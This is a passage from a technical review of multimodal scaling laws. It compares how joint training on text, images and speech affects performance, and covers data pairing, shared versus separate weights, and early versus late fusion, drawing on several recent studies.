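Image understanding is the clearest candidate to benefit from joint training. In an equal mixture of text and vision, the transfer coefficient is +0.400 and vision's capacity coefficient is −0.85. With these values, sharing the network raises the capacity penalty by roughly a quarter, while the help from text cuts the data penalty by about 10%. Joint training therefore helps only if the data penalty is at least two and a half times the capacity penalty, as in a large model trained on few images. In a model whose size and data are balanced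 for the least compute, the two penalties are about equal, and joint training would still do harm.

Scaling such a model along the compute-optimal path would not change this. That path keeps αA/N^α equal to βB/D^β, so the two penalties shrink in proportion and the sign of the total stays the same. A developer would have to grow the model faster than the data to turn the harm into a gain. In the 2023 law, by contrast, adding either parameters or data moves the model closer to a gain.

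Both conclusions depend partly on the equations chosen in advance. Including a positive constant C guarantees a crossing, while leaving it out means that all interactions must fade. Khandelwal and colleagues excluded the constant on theoretical grounds and did not report a fit that included it. Their runs show harm at the sizes tested, but those sizes were well below the 28 billion parameters at which the 2023 team predicted a crossing for speech and text, so the runs do not directly contradict the 2023 result.

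### What only paired data can teach

Khandelwal and colleagues' law has no term for whether examples from different modalities are paired. Ma and Narayanan isolated the effect of pairing by varying the number of paired examples while keeping the total number from each modality fixed. They trained classifiers, which choose an answer from a fixed list, and divided the information about each answer into what either modality can supply, what only one can supply, and what emerges only when both are present, which they call synergy.

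It differs from the mutual information discussed above. A recording and its transcript share much information, but either may be enough to answer a question about what the speaker said.

Their three tasks contain different amounts of joint-only information:

- Digits: the network sees a row of handwritten digits and hears a series of spoken ones. It must report one digit from the image, one from the audio, one that appears in both, and the last digit of a sum of one seen and one heard. Only the sum requires both sources.
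- Visual question answering: the network answers questions about photographs. The wording of the question alone often gives away the answer, so little of the information is joint-only.
- Photograph comparison: the network judges whether a sentence about two photographs is true. Models given only the photographs or only the sentence stay at chance.

More pairing lowered the loss in all three tasks. Some of the improvement came from the test examples all containing both modalities, a combination that a model trained without pairs had not been trained on. Ma and Narayanan checked this on the digits task by hiding the irrelevant modality during testing. Pairing then made no difference to digits that only one source supplied. It slightly worsened performance on the digit present in both sources but still helped with the sum.

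Unpaired data lowered the loss on everything except joint-only information. Its value also depended on having some pairs. In visual question answering, 124,000 extra unpaired questions lowered the loss by 0.92 nats when the model had 128 pairs, and by 1.20 nats when it had about 4,000. Pairs seem to teach the network how to use both inputs together, which makes what it learned from each input alone more useful.

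Learning joint-only information also required a minimum number of pairs, below which performance on the sum stayed at chance. With 32,000 examples per modality, the threshold was about 16,000 pairs for a simple network, 24,000 for a transformer and 32,000 for the convolutional network used in the main experiments. In the photograph task it varied between runs, with a median of about 2,550 pairs. The exact threshold is unsettled, since the paper elsewhere gives a minimum of about 2,900 pairs for the digits task. Mixing pairs throughout training worked best. When they all came at the start, the network learned the sum and then forgot it.

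Ma and Narayanan turned these findings into a law with a separate curve for each part of the information. The joint-only curve falls only as the number of pairs grows, and in some versions it stays flat until that number reaches the threshold. They fitted the law to runs in which fewer than half the examples were paired, then predicted the loss with full pairing. The best version had an average error of 3.2%. The best extension of an earlier law, the 2023 law with an added term for pairing, had an average error of 10.4%.

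That comparison somewhat overstates the new law's advantage. Ma and Narayanan tried 16 versions, whose errors on this test ranged from 3.2% to 11.1%, and the best one has 12 adjustable constants, while the extended 2023 law has eight. On a different test, of predictions for larger data sets, the advantage was much smaller, with errors of 3.9% and 5.1% for the best law of each type. The experiments also held model size fixed within each task, so they did not test the competition barrier.

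### Pairing in generative models

Ma and Narayanan's networks were small, with about half a million to 210 million trainable parameters, and learned from labelled data. A generative model has no separate label, and the pairing of modalities provides part of what it must predict. Ma and Narayanan leave open whether their law applies to such models.

Pairing also appears to matter for speech and text. In *Toward Joint Language Modeling for Speech Units and Text*, Chou, Chien and colleagues (2023) trained a 350-million-parameter model using a 5% sample of the 2023 study's speech data. The model showed no transfer between speech and text when trained only on unpaired data. Transfer appeared when the team added recordings joined to their transcripts, or sentences that switched between speech and text partway through.

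In *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text*, Sternberg, Maimon and Adi (2026) studied larger models, with about 3 billion parameters. They converted the network's internal state at each layer into a list of likely tokens and checked whether the written form of a spoken word was among the top ten. It was for about 49% of words when a third of the training tokens came from sentences that switched between speech and text, compared with about 4% when the model trained on speech and text without such sentences.

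Both of those models started from a network already trained on text. A model that started from random weights reached only about 2%, even with the switching sentences, so pairing was not enough by itself. More pairing was not always better, since the figure fell to about 3% when switching sentences made up five-sixths of the training tokens. Sternberg and colleagues also found that models with more recognisable words inside them tended to do better on simple spoken facts (rank correlation 0.70), but they did not test whether one caused the other.

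## What decides between competition and synergy

Under the 2023 law, training a larger model on more data is one way to overcome competition. Later experiments also varied what the second modality's data contained, which weights the modalities shared, and when in training they were combined.

### Scale

Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Modeling*, trained models from random weights on text and images. The models predict text one token at a time but generate images by diffusion, learning to remove noise from a corrupted picture. For each of several compute budgets, the team trained networks of different sizes, each on as many tokens as the budget allowed, and found the size with the lowest loss. The best size grew as C^a and the best number of tokens as C^b, where C is compute and a + b = 1.

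For text, a was 0.47 and b was 0.53, close to Chinchilla's even split. For images, they were 0.37 and 0.63. With ten times the compute, text therefore does best with 3.0 times the parameters and 3.4 times the data, while images do best with 2.3 times the parameters and 4.3 times the data, so one network cannot scale optimally for both. The ideal ratio of image data to text data is 14 times higher at 100 billion parameters than at 1 billion, and 51 times higher at a trillion, though both figures extrapolate far beyond the models the team trained.

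This need for data may come from generating images rather than from taking them as input. Shukor's models take in images but generate only text, and their optimal size grew at nearly the same rate for captions (a = 0.520) as for plain text (0.525).

Training one model on both text and images did not hurt its performance on text. At 10^21 operations, Tong and colleagues' joint model had a perplexity of 13.3 on web text, compared with 13.6 for a text-only model, and the two performed about equally across the whole range of compute. The joint model also made slightly better images than a model trained only to generate them. It did not start behind and then catch up, although the 2023 law suggests it would.

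This comparison calls for caution because the joint model has more weights than the text-only one. These models count as dense, but by default they have separate feed-forward layers for text and images. The paper also does not state whether a joint model's compute budget includes its image tokens. If it does, the joint model matched the text-only one after seeing much less text, which would be a much stronger result.

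Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, trained models of 189 million to 3.5 billion parameters on text and captioned images, varying the share of captioned images. The models write only text, so their caption loss measures how well they predict a caption from its picture. A larger share of captioned images lowered the caption loss but raised the loss on ordinary text, and scale did not remove that increase.

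The team fitted the size of each effect as a constant times N^−γ, where N is model size. For the gain on captions, γ was 0.5, so a model four times larger gained half as much. For the harm to text, γ was 0.02, so the harm barely shrank as models grew. Competition for capacity should ease in larger networks, so this result suggests a different cause. One possibility is that the model's predictions drift towards the style of captions, which would happen just as readily in a larger network.

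The two studies can both be right because they compare different things. Tong and colleagues compared a joint model with a text-only one. Liew and colleagues compared joint models with each other at a fixed token total, so every extra token of captioned images displaced a token of text. A joint model could match a text-only model at a moderate share of images and still do worse by a fixed amount when that share rises.

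The way one counts compute can even change the sign of the result. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, estimated how much compute a joint model needs to reach the same text loss as a text-only model:

| Multimodal tokens per text token | Extra total compute needed | Extra compute if the multimodal tokens gave text no help |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.7% | 10% |
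| 0.2 | 9.8% | 20% |
| 0.3 | 16.9% | 30% |

This is a disadvantage for a developer with a fixed budget. But the joint models needed 5 to 10% less compute on the text tokens themselves, so the other data helped by that measure. This help may have come from the text in the multimodal data, which included captions and illustrated documents. The estimate also comes from a fit that assumes the disadvantage is the same percentage at every budget, so it cannot show whether the disadvantage shrinks with scale.

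### What the other data contain

In *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2026) trained models on the same text but different images. They trained each model on 50 billion text tokens and 50 billion image tokens, then compared its text perplexity with that of a model trained on the text alone.

| Image data | Change in text perplexity |
|---|---|
| Plain coloured backgrounds | −0.211 |
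| Random noise | −0.183 |
| Video | +0.052 |
| Natural photographs | +0.075 |

The team concludes that simple data in one modality help the other, while complex data compete with it for capacity. The reverse test gave a similar result, with text made of single repeated letters improving image generation more than real web text did.

A plain blue square contains no information about English, so the kind of shared information the 2023 team proposed cannot explain the gain from backgrounds. The easy task must change how the network trains, but the experiment does not show how. The effects are also small. Text perplexity in the study's main runs with models of this size was between 15 and 19, so the harm from photographs is about half a per cent. Every run used the same random seed, so it is unknown how much the results would vary between runs.

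Real text and images did not help each other equally. When Han and colleagues held the image data at 50 billion tokens and added up to 200 billion tokens of text, the models became steadily better at answering questions about pictures and at generating them. Some of this improvement is unsurprising because the questions and prompts are text. But the models also improved at generating images without a prompt. This conflicts with the transfer coefficients of Khandelwal and colleagues, in which text harmed image generation.

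Adding captioned images to 50 billion tokens of text made the models slightly worse at language, and adding image generation had little effect. Han and colleagues attribute the harm largely to the wording of captions, which differs from that of ordinary text.

Tong and colleagues had tested this idea more directly, with models trained on 520 billion tokens of text and the same number of tokens of other data. Adding video without any text gave slightly better perplexity on web text than training on text alone, while adding captioned images from the web gave the worst perplexity of the mixtures they tried. They also measured how much three sets of captions differed from web text. The set that differed most from web text, which another model had written, did more damage than ordinary web captions.

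Liew and colleagues' constants fit the same explanation. A token of captioned-image data was worth 0.44 of a text token for learning text, while a token from illustrated web documents, whose prose is closer to ordinary text, was worth 0.77.

In *More Than Seeing*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of images from that of their captions. They trained pairs of models at six sizes, from 71 million to 3 billion active parameters. One model in each pair received real images, and the other received a blank vector in place of every piece of an image. The captions, the order of the data and the length of each example stayed the same. Within each pair, the loss on ordinary text differed by at most 0.13%, so the images themselves had almost no effect on it.

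The images made their own captions easier to predict, and this effect grew with the budget. Blanking the images raised the loss on text in the image-text examples by about 3.4% at the smallest budget and 8.1% at the largest. The models trained on real images also did better on some spatial tasks posed entirely in words, such as navigation, although their average text loss was no lower. An average over all text can therefore miss this kind of benefit.

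Caption wording is at most part of the explanation, however, because the photographs that raised perplexity by 0.075 in Han and colleagues' test mostly had no captions. The models in that test had to generate images, while those in the blanking experiment only took them as input. Generating realistic images may well use capacity that taking them as input does not.

### Shared weights

A transformer layer has two main parts. Attention lets each token draw on other tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. Han and colleagues tested which of these parts text and images should share. They used the simple data that had given the largest gains, which was plain backgrounds alongside real text and repeated letters alongside real photographs.

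| Parts with separate weights for text and images | Change in text perplexity | Change in image loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.272 | +0.0537 |
| Feed-forward layers | −0.211 | −0.0168 |
| Feed-forward layers and attention | −0.045 | −0.0064 |
| Feed-forward layers, attention and final normalisation | about 0 | about 0 |

With the same data, sharing all layers produced competition, while separating only the feed-forward layers produced synergy. The two results differ by 0.48 points of perplexity, which is more than the difference between plain backgrounds and photographs. The 2023 models were dense and used the same layers for text and images, so some of the competition they showed may have come from that design. Nobody has repeated this comparison at 30 billion parameters, the size at which the 2023 team reported the change from competition to synergy.

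The size of the gain depended on how the model represented images. It reached 0.266 with raw pixels but only 0.024 with separate image encoders for understanding and generation.

Tong and colleagues trained on about a trillion tokens of real data and found a larger benefit from separate feed-forward layers. Text perplexity fell from 15.93 to 15.13, and the generated images matched their prompts slightly better. Computation per token did not change, because each token still passes through only one feed-forward layer.

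The best version of the single model uses the separate layers, which increase the parameters it must store from 1.5 billion to 2.3 billion. Two entirely separate models would need 3 billion, so the layers take up just over half of the storage saved by using one model.

In a mixture of experts, training determines how the weights are divided between modalities. Shukor's team, whose study covered 457 models, gave each sparse model eight experts and routed each token to one of them. These models had a lower loss than dense models with the same number of active parameters, although the advantage shrank as the models grew. Many experts came to specialise in text or images, especially in the first and last layers. Learned routing also worked better than a fixed rule that sent images to one feed-forward layer and text to another.

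A mixture of experts also improves models trained on text alone, so these results do not establish that experts reduce competition. Testing that requires comparing a joint sparse model with a text-only sparse model. Tong and colleagues did this at 10^21 operations and found a perplexity of 12.3 for the joint model and 12.0 for the text-only model. Both were better than their dense counterparts, but the text-only model improved more. A developer would still choose the sparse joint model over the dense one, while accepting a small loss in text performance that the dense comparison did not show.

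Sparse models brought the data needs of text and images closer together. In Tong and colleagues' experiments, the data exponent for text rose from 0.53 to 0.59, while the exponent for images barely changed, from 0.63 to 0.64. But Wu and colleagues put the data exponent for text at about 0.35 in their own sparse models, so the best balance between parameters and data remains unsettled.

### Early and late fusion

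Most developers have added images to a finished text model, which is cheaper if the text model already exists. Whether this produces a better model depends on what the comparison holds constant.

Shukor uses "late fusion" in a different sense, for models that pass images through a separate encoder before combining them with text. The encoder and the rest of the model both start from random weights. These models did about as well as models without an encoder. Their loss fell with training compute C as C^−0.0494, compared with C^−0.0492 without an encoder. The models without an encoder were slightly better at small compute budgets, needed less memory and trained faster.

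A separate test in the same study compared a model trained from scratch on mixed data with one initialized from a text model already trained on more than 2 trillion tokens. The model trained from scratch caught up on captions within 100 billion multimodal tokens, but catching up on plain text and illustrated documents could take as many as a trillion.

Han and colleagues trained every model on a trillion tokens and varied how many were text alone before images were added. Models with a longer text-only phase did worse on nearly every visual task. Their language performance improved slightly, with almost no further gain once that phase exceeded 600 billion tokens. The comparison is biased toward early fusion, because models that started on images later also trained on fewer of them.

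To correct for that, the team trained larger sparse models on 2 trillion tokens and packed the images more densely into the last 40% of the late-fusion run. Early fusion still scored higher on language benchmarks (52.9% against 51.8%) and on questions about images (41.4% against 40.7%). However, image data made up half of the early-fusion run, or a trillion tokens, and the last 40% of a run has room for only 800 billion. Either the totals were not equal or the late phase contained almost no plain text, which would have hurt the late-fusion model's language scores for a different reason.

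Liew and colleagues show how serious that problem can be. They kept the amounts of text and captioned images fixed, at 56 billion tokens combined, and changed only the schedule. When the images were introduced later, they made up a larger share of the mixture from then on. The table gives three of their schedules for a 1-billion-parameter model, with perplexity calculated from the text loss.

| Start of captioned images | Their share from then on | Caption loss | Text loss | Text perplexity |
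|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the beginning | 45% | 0.966 | 3.026 | 21 |
| After about 25 billion text tokens | 78% | 0.903 | 3.159 | 24 |
| After all the text | 100% | 0.871 | 5.854 | 349 |

When the last phase of training used only captioned images, the model's ability to predict ordinary text collapsed. Keeping 22% plain text in the mixture prevented most of the damage. The team left the collapse out of its scaling law, so the law does not apply to training that ends on captioned images alone.

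Later fusion gave a lower caption loss, apparently the opposite of Han and colleagues' result. But the models' scores on visual questions did not track caption loss, and at 1 billion parameters the captions-only schedule had the worst score on one of the three visual tests. A model trained on a high concentration of captions at the end becomes good at writing captions, which is a narrower skill than understanding pictures. The advantage in caption loss also fell from 0.159 nats at 300 million parameters to 0.095 at 1 billion, while the harm to text performance did not shrink. Liew and colleagues therefore recommend early fusion, especially for large models.

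To investigate why starting mixed-modal training late might hurt performance, Han and colleagues took text models at different stages of training and trained each on the same further 200 billion tokens of mixed data. The longer a model had trained on text alone, the less it attended to image tokens and the weaker the signals were in its image layers. The team suggests that a strong text model can often predict an answer from the words, so learning to use the image helps it less. The measurements are consistent with that explanation, but they do not show that the weaker signals caused the lower scores.

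### What developers report about deployed models

All these experiments used models far smaller than the largest in commercial use. Reports on deployed models seldom isolate the effect of joint training.

Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Omni handles text, images, audio and video. *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes its text ability as on par with that of Qwen3.5-Plus-Instruct, a related model, although most of its scores are slightly lower. These scores show how well the two finished models perform, but not how the extra modalities affected text ability, because differences in data or later training could hide a loss in text ability from joint training or create the appearance of one.

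The report on its predecessor, *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2025), does include a controlled comparison. The team trained a text-only model, a vision-only model and a joint model with the same number of parameters, and gave the joint model the same text and vision data as the other two. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the joint model scored 81.69 and the text-only model 81.24. These scores are consistent with the team's report of no loss in language ability, but the difference is too small to show a gain.
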